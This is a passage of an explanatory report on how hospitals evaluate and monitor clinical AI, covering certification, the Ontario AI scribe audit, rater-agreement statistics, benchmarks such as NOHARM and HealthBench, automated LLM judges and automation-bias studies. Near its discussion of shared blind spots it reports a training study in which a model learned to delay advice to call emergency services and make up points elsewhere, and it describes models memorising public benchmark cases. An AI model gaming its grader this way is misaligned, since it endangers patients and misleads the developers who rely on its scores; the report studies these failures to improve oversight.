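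None of this binds a hospital. The certification is voluntary, and according to the law firm Hooper Lundy, it does not evaluate individual products or decide which uses are appropriate. A certificate can show a patient that the hospital has a process for choosing and monitoring its AI scribe, but it is not evidence that the scribe's notes are accurate. However, National Law Review expects the guidance to inform future accreditation, which hospitals find much harder to ignore. A patient's lawyer might also cite the guidance as evidence of what a reasonable hospital does.

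### What a hospital AI committee does

Most hospitals that use predictive AI make several people or groups responsible for evaluating it. Chang and colleagues found that 66% of these hospitals named a dedicated committee or task force, 60% named department leaders and 41% named IT staff. Three-quarters named more than one party, and a quarter named four. The analysts compare this to banks, where front-line staff, risk managers and internal auditors each check financial models. Sharing responsibility works if each party has a different job, but if four groups have the same job, each may leave it to the others.

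Hackensack Meridian Health, a health system in New Jersey, announced in July 2026 that it was the first to earn the Joint Commission's AI certification (Hackensack Meridian Health, 2026). Its chief digital officer, Joel Klein, describes the assessment in Digital Health Insights' *Hackensack Meridian earns first Joint Commission AI certification* (2026). The assessor picked one tool from the health system's inventory and asked for everything connected with it: the vendor contract, the data staff had used to evaluate it, the steps they took to introduce it and how they had rated its risk. The assessor then asked the tool's users whether they followed it slavishly, found it helpful or even knew it existed.

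Those documents correspond to the stages of a committee's work. Before purchase, the committee decides whether the hospital needs the product and how much harm a mistake could do. A tool that drafts appointment reminders needs less scrutiny than one that answers questions about medicines. The committee then needs results from tests on the hospital's own records. For the clarithromycin tool, it might also ask a pharmacist to write 50 messages from invented patients whose medicines interact. It also has to find out from the vendor which records the system receives. After approval, it adds the product to the inventory and decides who may use it and who will monitor its performance. Klein says AI products now arrive so fast that even the inventory is difficult to keep.

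One emergency nurse told the assessor that she treats the tool's output as another data point, like a white blood cell count. This is a sensible way to use a risk score, which a nurse can consider alongside other results. It is harder to apply to a chart summary, because its reader may not see the rest of the record.

Klein gives no example of a tool that Hackensack Meridian withdrew. Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2026) write in *Large language models require a new form of oversight* that, to withdraw a tool, a hospital has to decide in advance who will find the cause of a decline, who must be told and what staff will use instead. If clinicians have lost the habit of writing discharge summaries, switching off the tool that writes them may cause new errors, so Kellogg and colleagues want staff to practise important tasks regularly without AI.

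### Monitoring abilities instead of products

The same paper argues that hospitals should change what they monitor. Hospitals usually monitor each product separately, a method that developed alongside predictive models. A sepsis model learns from past patients at particular hospitals, and its accuracy declines as patients and treatments change, so a hospital knows what kind of decline to expect. Developers train a language model on a vast and mostly undisclosed collection of text and do not fit it to one clinical task. Its performance may shift because medical knowledge has changed, somebody has rewritten its instructions, or the vendor has updated it without telling the hospital.

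Kellogg and colleagues therefore propose capability-based monitoring, which groups tasks by the ability they require, such as summarising, translating or clinical reasoning. In their imagined example, a hospital uses a language model to write visit notes, hospital-stay summaries and discharge instructions. Staff report missing information in each, but too rarely for anyone to see a pattern. When the hospital pools the reports, it finds that the errors occur when the input is too long, and it shortens the input for all three tasks.

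An example with invented numbers shows why pooling helps. Suppose three tasks each normally produce three such reports a month, and this month each produces five. A single task would reach five or more by chance in about 18% of months, so nobody would worry about that rise alone. Together, the tasks normally produce nine reports, and they would reach 15 or more by chance in only about 4% of months.

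No hospital could have people score every ability of every model by hand. Kellogg and colleagues suggest using automated measures, including other AI models that grade the output, to screen large volumes of text, and having people review what is flagged. The grading models also need regular checks against human judgement. A smaller hospital might manage with a "lite" version that uses simple samples and manual review to check summarising and basic safety limits.

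The proposal is persuasive for faults in a shared model but weaker for faults in one product. The clarithromycin reply went wrong because the tool never received the outside prescription. If the hospital pooled reports about that tool with reports about a scribe that doesn't have this problem, the pattern might be harder to see. Kellogg and colleagues recognise this and advise hospitals to confirm that a failure comes from the model and not the system around it. They would also keep separate monitoring for very high-risk tools and a full evaluation of every product before use.

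Hospitals may struggle to group their products. Richwine and colleagues found that 85% of hospitals using generative AI in 2025 had tools from outside developers, who may not say which model a product runs on. Clinicians may also build tools for their own use without telling anyone. Pooling also cannot reveal an omission that neither a reader nor an automated judge has noticed. Kellogg and colleagues present no trial of the method, so it is still unknown whether it finds more errors than monitoring each product separately.

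### How Ontario bought its AI scribes

An official audit in Canada shows the risk of relying on suppliers' own statements. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, listed 20 approved AI scribe vendors from which doctors and other health workers could buy. To qualify, vendors declared that their products met certain requirements, such as producing comprehensive notes. Supply Ontario then gave every vendor the same two recordings of simulated consultations, and medical professionals from two provincial health organisations assessed the resulting notes.

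All 20 approved products made errors, according to the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026). Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Nine fabricated information, such as a referral for therapy that nobody had mentioned or the statement "no masses found". Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two notes.

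Omissions were thus the most common error, although summaries of the audit can suggest otherwise. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, reports incomplete documentation in 30% of products, but this counts only the six with gaps in both tests. The figure is 85% when products with gaps in at least one test are counted.

Two recordings are too few to show how often a product errs in practice, and the C.D. Howe Institute says the results apply to tools in use up to summer 2025. The test may also have made the products look better than they are, because vendors generated the notes on their own premises and could have run a recording several times and submitted the best result. They did have to declare that they had not edited the notes.

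The errors had little effect on who won approval. Accuracy was worth 20 of the 530 points, or 4%, while a vendor's presence in Ontario was worth 159. Vendors needed 371 points in total but no minimum in any category, so a product could score zero for accuracy and still pass. The Auditor General of Ontario recommended more weight for accuracy, security and bias, and a minimum score for each. Supply Ontario accepted the minimum scores but rejected the change in weights, arguing that its mandatory and technical criteria already gave these matters enough emphasis. The mandatory criteria relied on the vendors' own declarations, which weakens that argument.

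Danyaal Raza and Sheryl Spithoff, two Ontario family doctors who use scribes, consider this reliance on unverified claims more important than the fabrications that made headlines. In Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons*, they recall that doctors were assured that approved scribes met provincial requirements. Such an assurance can itself do harm if doctors who believe it read the notes less carefully.

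CP24 (2026) reports that Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement, responded to the audit by saying that humans are still part of the process. Doctors had guidelines telling them to review each note, but the software did not require them to confirm that they had. The Auditor General wanted vendors to add that step, and Supply Ontario agreed to study whether future contracts could require it. A mandatory confirmation would give the province a record that a doctor had clicked a button, but a doctor could click it without comparing the drug in the note with the one prescribed.

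## Studies of how AI-written clinical text is rated

Ontario's test, in which medical professionals assessed notes from two simulated consultations, was a small version of the usual way to test AI-generated clinical content before release. Clinicians read a sample of the output and score it against a rubric, a written list of criteria with instructions for judging each one. Developers then use these scores as the standard for comparing models, choosing between versions of a product and checking the automated systems that rate the rest of the text.

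### What a rubric measures

Raters using a rubric may score a text on each criterion, such as 1 to 5 for accuracy, pick the better of two texts, or decide whether one text contains a defined fault. Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026) used all three formats on German hospital documents in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, and point out that mistakes in each have different consequences. Wrong scores can lead a hospital to choose an unfit product, and wrong comparisons can lead a developer to release the worse of two versions. Wrong pass-or-fail decisions let harmful text through or create false alarms.

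Raters will usually overlook a fault that no criterion covers. The clarithromycin reply would get full marks on a rubric for patient messages that covered accuracy, tone and clarity. To catch the missing simvastatin warning, raters would need the patient's medication list and a criterion about drug interactions. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, warn that rubrics can narrow as researchers build them, because criteria that raters apply consistently are easier to keep than criteria that need clinical judgement.

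The instructions given to raters can affect ratings as much as the criteria do. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) ran 142 simulated consultations through three commercial scribes. An AI model proposed 13,678 possible errors in the 565 resulting notes and judged 5,898 of them important enough to pursue. The same model and one from another developer then tried to refute each of those. By this strict standard, 31.3% of notes contained at least one error. A physician on the team upheld 20 of 21 confirmed errors, and an outside clinician upheld all 12 they were given.

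The researchers then had the same model re-review part of the sample with a more lenient instruction for confirming errors. The share of proposed errors it confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained an error. A hospital that compares two vendors' error rates therefore learns little unless both vendors used the same rubric and instructions.

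### Agreement beyond chance

Researchers test whether a rubric gives consistent results by having two or more clinicians rate the same texts independently. Sun, Gibbons and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Benchmarks* that studies with several raters should always report how well the raters agreed. But the simple percentage of agreement can mislead, because two raters who accept nearly everything will agree most of the time, whatever they read.

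Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance. Suppose two doctors judge the same 100 notes. Both accept 85 and both reject 5. Of the other 10, each doctor rejects 5 that the other accepts. Their raw agreement is 90%.

Each doctor accepts 90 notes in total. If their decisions were unrelated, they would both accept 81% of the notes (0.9 × 0.9) and both reject 1% (0.1 × 0.1), so they would agree on 82% by chance. Kappa measures how much of the remaining 18 percentage points they achieved:

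kappa = (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so 0.44 is only moderate agreement. Of the 15 notes that at least one doctor rejected, both doctors rejected only 5.

Kappa also depends on how common the faults are. If the two doctors had both accepted 45 notes, both rejected 45 and disagreed on 10, raw agreement would still be 90%, but kappa would be 0.80. Some researchers think kappa understates agreement when faults are rare and use Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently. For the original example, AC1 is 0.88.

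An AI safety check can have a high AC1 and still miss every unsafe note, as an example from Abou Mrad and colleagues shows. Two AI systems each check 100 notes, five of them unsafe, and agree with clinicians on 95. The first system passes every note, while the second catches all five unsafe notes but wrongly flags five safe ones. By the standard formulas, their AC1 values are nearly identical, at 0.95 and 0.94, while their kappas are 0 and 0.64. The detection rate, 0% for the first system and 100% for the second, would be the most useful measure for choosing between them.

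### What a clean sample cannot rule out

Even perfectly consistent raters can miss rare errors when they read only a sample of notes. Suppose they read 300 randomly chosen notes and find no severe errors. If 1% of all notes contained a severe error, the chance of finding none in the sample would be about 5% (0.99^300). The hospital can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1%. If its doctors sign 100,000 notes a year, as many as 1,000 could still contain a severe error.

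Dividing three by the number of clean notes gives an approximate upper limit on the rate of severe errors. This assumes the raters would have noticed every one. If they notice only 60%, the limit rises to about 1.7%, or 1,700 notes a year.

Many published tests are much smaller. *Guideline-Concordant Answer Quality of Five Large Language Models* reports no major errors in the answers that ChatGPT models gave to 26 questions about hip replacement. The researchers warn that this does not demonstrate safety, and by the same calculation the true rate of major errors could be as high as about 11%. Studies often do not assess harm. Sufi and Mahmoud (2026), in *Generative AI and large language models in medicine*, describe a review of research on medical text summarisation. The review found that only 7% of studies included external validation and 3% assessed patient safety.

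### The NOHARM benchmark

Having experts rate possible clinical actions once saves their time, because researchers can reuse the ratings to score any number of AI answers. Wu and colleagues built the NOHARM benchmark this way. They chose 100 cases across ten specialties from 4,356 electronic requests for specialist advice at Stanford, and altered details to protect the patients' identities. For each case, specialists picked ten further changes that should not affect the advice, which produced 1,000 variants.

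Eight AI models suggested both appropriate and inappropriate tests, treatments and follow-up for each case. After the researchers merged similar suggestions, 4,249 possible actions remained. Three physicians independently rated each action from 1 to 9, producing 12,747 ratings. A rating of 7 or more means the doctor should take the action, and a rating of 3 or less means the doctor should not. The further a rating is from the middle of the scale, the greater the potential harm from making the wrong choice. Leaving out an action rated 9 or recommending one rated 1 counts as a severe error.

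The physicians reached 95.5% concordance on appropriate and inappropriate actions, meaning that all three ratings fell within a three-point range. Ratings of 7, 8 and 9 therefore count as concordant, although they mean that all three physicians think the doctor should take the action but one considers the harm of omitting it mild, another moderate and another severe. The figure is good evidence that the physicians agreed on what to do, but weaker evidence that they agreed on how severe the harm would be. Wu and colleagues partly dealt with this problem by counting an error as severe only if all three physicians had rated it so. The figure is also not corrected for chance agreement.

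The main analysis covered 20 recent language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. If a doctor had followed the advice directly, it could have caused severe harm in 2.9% of cases with the best system and 24.6% with the worst. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases. Most of the severe errors were omissions.

These percentages are more useful for comparing systems than for predicting how many patients would be hurt. The automated grader often counted an action as omitted when the answer implied it without stating it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might arrange without being told. The cases came from outpatient consultations that had puzzled a primary care doctor, so the rates may not apply to routine visits or hospital care.

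Whether specialised clinical tools outperform general-purpose models depends on the test. The clinical search tools did better on NOHARM, which also supplied the cases for a randomised study of physicians. But TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* describes a *Nature Medicine* study in which general-purpose models outperformed two specialised tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI.

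Developers can also tune a model to a particular test without making it better at anything else, a problem that FDA scientists discuss in *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare* (Garcia, Sidulova and Badano, 2025). Wu and colleagues kept some of their cases private to detect this. When they had two models memorise the public cases, both scored nearly perfectly on those cases but not on the private ones. None of the systems they were evaluating showed that pattern.

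### How often physicians agree

The largest public set of physician ratings comes from HealthBench, a benchmark that OpenAI built from conversations about health. Physicians wrote criteria for a good answer, and other physicians marked whether AI answers met them. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. Each case was one answer judged against one criterion, usually by two physicians. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases.

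That agreement is weaker than it sounds, because the physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met and so would often have agreed by chance. Treating every case as if it had two raters gives a kappa of a little under 0.4, slightly lower than that of the two doctors in the earlier example. Disagreement was above average, at 25.8%, on whether an answer handled emergency referrals properly, which is worrying because mistakes there can be fatal.

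Most of the variation in physicians' verdicts (81.8%) depended on the particular case. Differences between criteria explained 15.8%, and differences between physicians explained only 2.4%, so the disagreement was not caused by a few unusually strict or lenient physicians. Physicians mostly agreed about clearly good or bad answers and split on borderline ones. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. This suggests that raters should see more of the patient's record, although missing information explained only about 3% of the disagreement.

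Clinicians agree more when they have something definite to look for. Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, asked medical experts whether individual statements in AI answers were factual and whether the answers included facts from a prepared list of essential facts. The experts agreed more on whether the listed facts were included than on whether statements were factual. In Pakull and colleagues' study, clinicians who compared pairs of German discharge summaries agreed almost perfectly on which summary a person had written, but much less on which was more complete.

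The table also includes a Japanese version of HealthBench, from *JHealthBench-L* (2026), and the PDQI-9, a widely used scale for rating clinical notes. The PDQI-9 result comes from an older study of 220 emergency department notes that Fox and colleagues cite.

| What the raters judged | Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an answer meets a criterion (Japanese HealthBench) | Kappa | 0.51 |
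| Whether a statement is factual | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.51 |
| Whether an answer includes a listed essential fact | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.74 |
| Which discharge summary is more complete | AC1 | 0.51 |
| Which discharge summary a person wrote | AC1 | 0.93 |
| Quality of an emergency department note (PDQI-9) | Correlation | 0.07 |

These measures are not interchangeable, and a small difference between two rows means little. But the PDQI-9 result shows almost no relationship between raters' scores, so a note's score on that scale depended largely on who rated it. The two rows on completeness and listed facts suggest that developers would get more reliable ratings of omissions if experts wrote down what the text must contain before anyone scored it.

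### How automated judges work

Clinicians cannot rate everything that AI systems write. One vendor's scribe drafts notes for more than a million encounters a week, according to Abou Mrad and colleagues. Developers therefore use automated judges, AI models that grade another model's output. *Artificial Authority* describes a judge that scored summaries of patients' records with the PDSQI-9, an instrument covering nine qualities such as accuracy and thoroughness. The judge took 22 seconds per summary, while physicians took about ten minutes.

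The judge's prompt normally contains the text to grade, the source material, the criteria and the required format of the verdict. Developers can add detailed rules for applying each criterion or examples of texts that clinicians have already scored. They can also combine the verdicts of several judges. Pakull and colleagues found that detailed rules moved the scores of all six models they tested further from the experts' scores, while examples brought most models closer. No style of prompt improved all three of scoring, comparison and error detection for any model.

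To validate a judge, researchers have it rate texts that clinicians have rated independently. They then compare its agreement with the clinicians to the clinicians' agreement with one another. They should test it on texts that the developers did not use to adjust it. In *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026), for example, physicians rated reports on 110 cases to calibrate a judge, which then scored reports on 190 others.

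On average, good LLM judges agree with clinicians about as well as clinicians agree with one another. NOHARM's grader, which checked whether an AI answer included each action in the rubric, had a kappa of 0.80 with physicians, compared with 0.78 between physicians. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* reports a kappa of 0.85 with physicians on answers to real patients' questions about surgery. Those tasks have clear categories, but in *MeditronFO* (2026) a judge also agreed with physicians on HealthBench's criteria slightly more than physicians agreed with one another.

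Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a review of 49 healthcare studies that used automated judges. Thirteen of the studies had no validation by human experts, and the other 36 used a median of three experts.

### Why agreement with clinicians is not enough

A judge that agrees with clinicians also repeats their errors. Suppose ten of 100 draft replies lack a vital warning, and the clinicians who rate them notice only six of the ten. A perfect judge would flag all ten and agree with the clinicians on 96 replies. A judge that missed the same four as the clinicians would agree with them on all 100, so a developer that chose the judge with the higher agreement would choose the worse one.

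Researchers can reduce the problem by having clinicians discuss disputed cases and settle on one answer. In this example, the perfect judge's four extra flags would prompt the clinicians to look again. But nobody would reopen a case that the judge and the clinicians had both passed. Abou Mrad and colleagues therefore recommend that reviewers who do not know the judge's verdict check a random sample of the cases on which the judge and the clinicians agree.

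Clinicians' own notes are also an imperfect standard. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with transcripts of the consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy with its transcript, with an average of 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. The comparison was strict, since a concise note can properly leave some facts out. Still, developers commonly score AI scribes against notes like these, and a developer that treats the notes as correct could penalise a scribe for recording something the clinician had forgotten to write down.

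An automated judge can also agree with experts on average and still miss the errors that matter most. Pakull and colleagues examined what would happen if a hospital replaced its expert panel with the automated judge that had matched experts best on each task. The judge gave a different score in 57.2% of decisions and changed the winner in 41.7% of comparisons between discharge summaries. In letters to cancer patients, it missed 10% of the major or critical errors (plausible range 5% to 18%) and raised many false alarms. A hospital could run all six models on its own computers, so stronger commercial models may do better.

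The form of the question can also affect how useful a judge is. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe a test of judges on a decision support system for children's care. The judges agreed with physicians when they rated safety on a graded scale, but with a pass-or-fail prompt they passed 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians considered unsafe.

### Omissions and automated judges

Automated judges are especially poor at detecting omissions. Fox and colleagues made 500 pairs of notes, each with a sound note and a copy containing one error. In 298 pairs the copy lacked a fact from the consultation, and in 202 it contained an added or altered one. A judge succeeded if it gave the faulty copy a lower score, and guessing would succeed half the time. Across eight judge designs, the success rate was 79% to 94% for added or altered facts but 50% to 63% for missing ones.

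The researchers tried different wording, voting among several judgements and software that automatically improves prompts, but none of these made the judge reliable at flagging individual notes with omissions. They argue that an omission leaves no text for the judge to examine. The judge did better when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. Even so, the most sensitive version flagged only 36.9% of the notes with omissions, along with 6.2% of the sound notes.

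This method would help less with the clarithromycin reply. The transcript can supply the list for a visit note because the note should contain facts mentioned during the visit. But nobody had mentioned the interaction with simvastatin, so the judge would have to see both prescriptions and work out from medical knowledge that the reply needed a warning.

Judges may reach the correct verdict for the wrong reason. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a study of answers to patients in which judges and clinicians sometimes agreed that an answer was incomplete but rarely named the same omission. A developer that counted only the verdicts would record these cases as successes and might then fix something the clinicians had not complained about.

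### Judge drift and shared blind spots

A validated judge can change when its vendor updates the underlying model, even if the product keeps its name. This is called judge drift. In *MeditronFO*, one model scored 6.9 points higher on HealthBench with a different judge than with OpenAI's original one, and 11.6 points higher on the hardest questions. If a hospital's scribe scored seven points higher after a judge update, its notes might be no better than before.

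To tell whether a change in scores comes from the judge or from the notes, a hospital can have the judge regularly rescore a fixed set of notes that clinicians have labelled. Since these notes stay the same, any clear shift in their scores must come from the judge. But patients and documentation change, so the hospital also needs clinicians to review recent notes. If they find more notes without follow-up instructions while the judge's scores stay level, the judge is not detecting the problem.

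The judge may also have the same weaknesses as the model that wrote the text. *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)* had GPT-4o rate several models' answers, including its own. Its ratings differed significantly from those of human reviewers, and the paper suggests that it may have recognised its own writing. Pakull and colleagues found a bias towards AI-written discharge summaries in all six judges they tested, and in some it was stronger than in the model that had written the summaries. Experts favoured the human-written summary in 84.6% of comparisons, but the best judge did so in only 66.3%. The judges probably favoured a style that language models share, so choosing a judge from another company may not remove the bias.

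Models from different developers seem to make somewhat different errors. When Wu and colleagues had AI models review one another's advice, teams that combined several developers' models did better than models reviewing advice from their own developer's models. The gain also depended on having a strong model as the final reviewer.

When several AI judges agree on a rating, it may still not match the ratings of human experts. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, identified the parts of a rubric on which five AI judges disagreed most and had one of the five models rewrite them more clearly. On a set of news summaries, the judges then agreed more with one another but no more with human experts. On HealthBench, the rewriting improved neither kind of agreement.

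Shared blind spots do more damage when developers use a judge's scores to change the product. Abou Mrad and colleagues give the example of a scribe that leaves out the instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. If the judge does not check follow-up instructions, the developer may select a version of the scribe that omits them more often. In one training study they cite, a model learned to delay decisive advice, such as calling emergency services, and to make up the lost points by adding other advice.

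They propose that clinicians, without seeing the judge's scores, compare the changed product with the old one on cases the developer has not used. In its August discussion paper, the FDA asks how to evaluate an AI system that supervises another, but does not say what evidence a developer would need for a change that a judge selected.

### Unsupported diagnoses in the record

Errors that every check misses can reappear later, because AI systems increasingly read records that other AI systems helped to write. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci, 2026) studied this using records of 300 hospital admissions that predated language models. The researchers added AI-written text to the records and had other models write the part of the discharge summary that describes the hospital stay.

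One experiment tested the effect of note bloat, the build-up of repetitive text in a record. The researchers added AI-written summaries of earlier notes until the summaries made up as much as half of the record. An automated judge then rated the accuracy of the main model's discharge summaries about half a point lower, on a five-point scale, than when the researchers added the same amount of text copied from human notes. This effect was modest, about half the normal variation between two attempts at the same summary. Having an AI model reword the copied notes did not change the ratings, so the problem seems to lie in what AI summaries include and leave out.

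The other experiment concerned diagnostic overcall, in which an AI system lists a diagnosis as possible although the record does not support it. For example, if a patient keeps asking whether a cancer has returned, a doctor might write that a return is unlikely, and an AI system might then report that the doctors are considering it. The researchers planted a cautiously worded diagnosis of this kind in each record. The main model repeated it in 24.6% of summaries when the condition often accompanies the patient's main illness and in 16.1% when it rarely does.

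Standard metrics did not detect the change. They measure a summary's overall quality or its similarity to the clinician's version, and one unsupported phrase barely affects either, even though it might lead the next doctor to order a scan.

A clinician on the research team then reviewed 24 pairs of summaries without knowing which came from the altered records. The clinician and the automated judge agreed in 22 pairs about whether the planted diagnosis had carried over (kappa 0.83), so the judge was reliable at its assigned task. But the clinician accepted only 14 of the 24 planted diagnoses as genuine overcalls. The other ten test cases therefore did not contain the error that the researchers meant to study. A developer that reported only the judge's agreement with the clinician would have missed that ten cases were invalid.

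Seven of the 14 genuine overcalls appeared in the new summaries, and the clinician judged five of those seven likely to lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment. With only 14 cases, the true share of overcalls that carry over into new summaries could be from about 27% to 73%. The study shows that the problem can happen and that common metrics can miss it, but not how often it happens in hospitals today.

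### When a second checker adds protection

An automated judge could also serve as a second check on each text, alongside a clinician. The earlier calculation on stacked checks showed that the judge's value depends on whether it catches errors the clinician misses. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, propose a way for hospitals to measure this. Clinicians record their diagnosis and plan for each case before seeing the model's answer, and the model works from the same information. Reviewers then compare both answers with an agreed correct one and count the errors made only by the clinician, only by the model, and by both.

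Amoei and colleagues give an invented example of 1,000 cases in which only the clinician is wrong in 80, only the model is wrong in 60, and both are wrong in 15. The clinician is therefore wrong in 95 cases and the model in 75. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about seven cases (9.5% of 7.5% of the 1,000 cases), so the 15 shared errors are about twice the number expected. Amoei and colleagues suggest that a hospital might reject a tool if the shared errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected under independence.

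That threshold seems too strict as a test of whether the tool helps. Even with the larger overlap, the model is right in 80 of the 95 cases that the clinician gets wrong. The benefit depends more on how the hospital settles the 140 cases in which only one of them is right. Settling them all correctly would leave 15 errors, always deferring to the model would leave 75, and always ignoring it would leave 95. Amoei and colleagues recommend sending disagreements to an independent second clinician, which in this example would mean reviewing at least 14% of cases again.

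People and AI models may complement each other better than two AI models do. Amoei and colleagues cite a study of 2,133 written cases in which the models' errors resembled one another more than they resembled physicians' errors. But a person's and a model's answers can become less independent if one sees the other's first. In an analysis of 58 cases from a trial, the model's answer included every diagnosis on the clinician's list in 48% of cases when it answered second, compared with 3% when it answered first.

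By the same reasoning, a judge that screens drafts before a clinician reads them could add useful protection against a wrong dose or an invented test result, since current judges detect added and altered facts fairly well. It would add much less protection against a missing warning.

Few hospitals would have enough cases to run the proposed audit on their own. At the error rates in the example, even a clinician and a model with independent errors would meet the threshold in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases, because the estimate of the overlap between their errors would be too uncertain. With 20,000 cases, they would meet it in 60% of audits. A large health system or a developer with many customers could pool enough cases, but would have to check that the overlap was similar at each hospital. Amoei and colleagues know of no published audit of this kind on a hospital's own cases.

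## Experiments on whether clinicians notice wrong AI output

Clinicians may read AI-written text much less critically when they are working through an inbox of patient messages than when they are rating it for a study and know that their job is to find faults. To measure how well clinicians catch errors while they work, researchers give them AI output to use, some of it wrong, and count how often the errors remain in the final message or diagnosis.

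Researchers often plant errors in the AI output because natural ones can be too rare to study. If one draft in 1,000 lacks a vital warning and a doctor spends half a minute on each, the doctor will read for more than eight hours, on average, before reaching a faulty one. Planting errors also settles in advance what counts as an error, which expert raters often dispute.

To find out how much the AI contributed to the errors that remain after clinicians review its output, researchers also need to know how clinicians perform without it. A doctor who sends a reply that overlooks a blood clot might have overlooked the clot without an AI draft.

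### Wrong suggestions and missing prompts in mammography

Many of the earlier experiments used medical images. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an influential one by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. The radiologists rated each image on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. They also saw a suggested rating, which they believed came from a new AI product but which the researchers had prepared. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

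| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped the radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study, but even the very experienced ones gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The study's figures compare right suggestions with wrong ones, so they do not show how the radiologists would have rated the same images with no suggestion. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* also reports that training protected against automation bias in breast imaging, though it tested only 20 residents on written cases.

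Clinicians' tendency to follow bad advice may have little to do with whether it comes from AI. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert. It reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. If that holds generally, labelling a draft as AI-written will do little to make readers more careful.

When AI fails to flag a cancer, the radiologist has no wrong rating to disagree with. In a 2026 eye-tracking study that Sánchez also reviews, ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% without the prompts to 39% with them.

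This result is closer to the clarithromycin reply, because the readers had no false statement to reject. The same people also read the same examinations unaided, a comparison that the Dratsch study lacks. However, there were few readers, and the researchers deliberately filled the test set with cases that the AI got wrong. The study is good evidence that a missing prompt can make a reader less likely to find a cancer, but it does not give a reliable estimate of how often this happens in routine screening.

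### Twenty doctors and a simulated inbox

Biro and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with replies to patients, published in *npj Digital Medicine*. They gave 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore-Washington area 18 messages from fictitious patients, each with an AI-generated draft reply. The physicians could edit a draft before sending it.

Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes errors in four drafts. One had a typo in the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth attributed a child's signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to a stomach bug.

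In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians reviewed four AI-drafted replies that contained errors. They missed the errors in two-thirds of these drafts on average, and at least 13 physicians missed each error. One physician corrected all four drafts, and the other 19 each sent at least one reply with an error in it.

Between 35% and 45% of the physicians (seven to nine people) sent each faulty draft unedited. Since at least 13 missed each error, at least four must have edited each faulty draft without correcting the error. A hospital that assumes edited drafts have been checked would count those replies as successful reviews.

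Only five physicians flagged the draft about the child. It gave generic advice about stomach viruses, which may be reasonable for a child who has one, so physicians had to think of a diagnosis the draft did not mention to catch the mistake. Catching the missing simvastatin warning also required thinking of something the draft left out. But physicians missed the typo and the outdated guidance at least 65% of the time too, so the study provides little evidence that omissions are much harder to catch than visible mistakes.

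It does not rule the idea out either. Each type of error appeared in only one draft, and if 13 of 20 physicians miss an error, the true miss rate could be between about 43% and 82%. Some physicians may also have noticed the typo and thought it too trivial to fix.

The study had no group of physicians who replied without drafts. Some physicians might have mistaken the child's illness for a stomach virus even without a draft, especially with only a short message to go on. The typo is harder to explain this way, because a physician writing from scratch would have had no reason to reproduce it.

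In a survey afterwards, 95% of the physicians called the drafts helpful, 90% trusted them, 80% said they reduced mental workload and 75% considered them safe to use. If a hospital asked doctors like these whether they felt able to supervise such a tool, they would probably say yes, despite having missed most of its errors. Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians' vigilance may have declined because most of the drafts were sound. They also mention burnout and the tendency to accept a plausible explanation without looking for another, but the study did not test which of these was responsible.

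### Physicians who had trained in AI literacy

A hospital might respond to results like these by training its staff. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, *NEJM AI*, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians, all of whom had already completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

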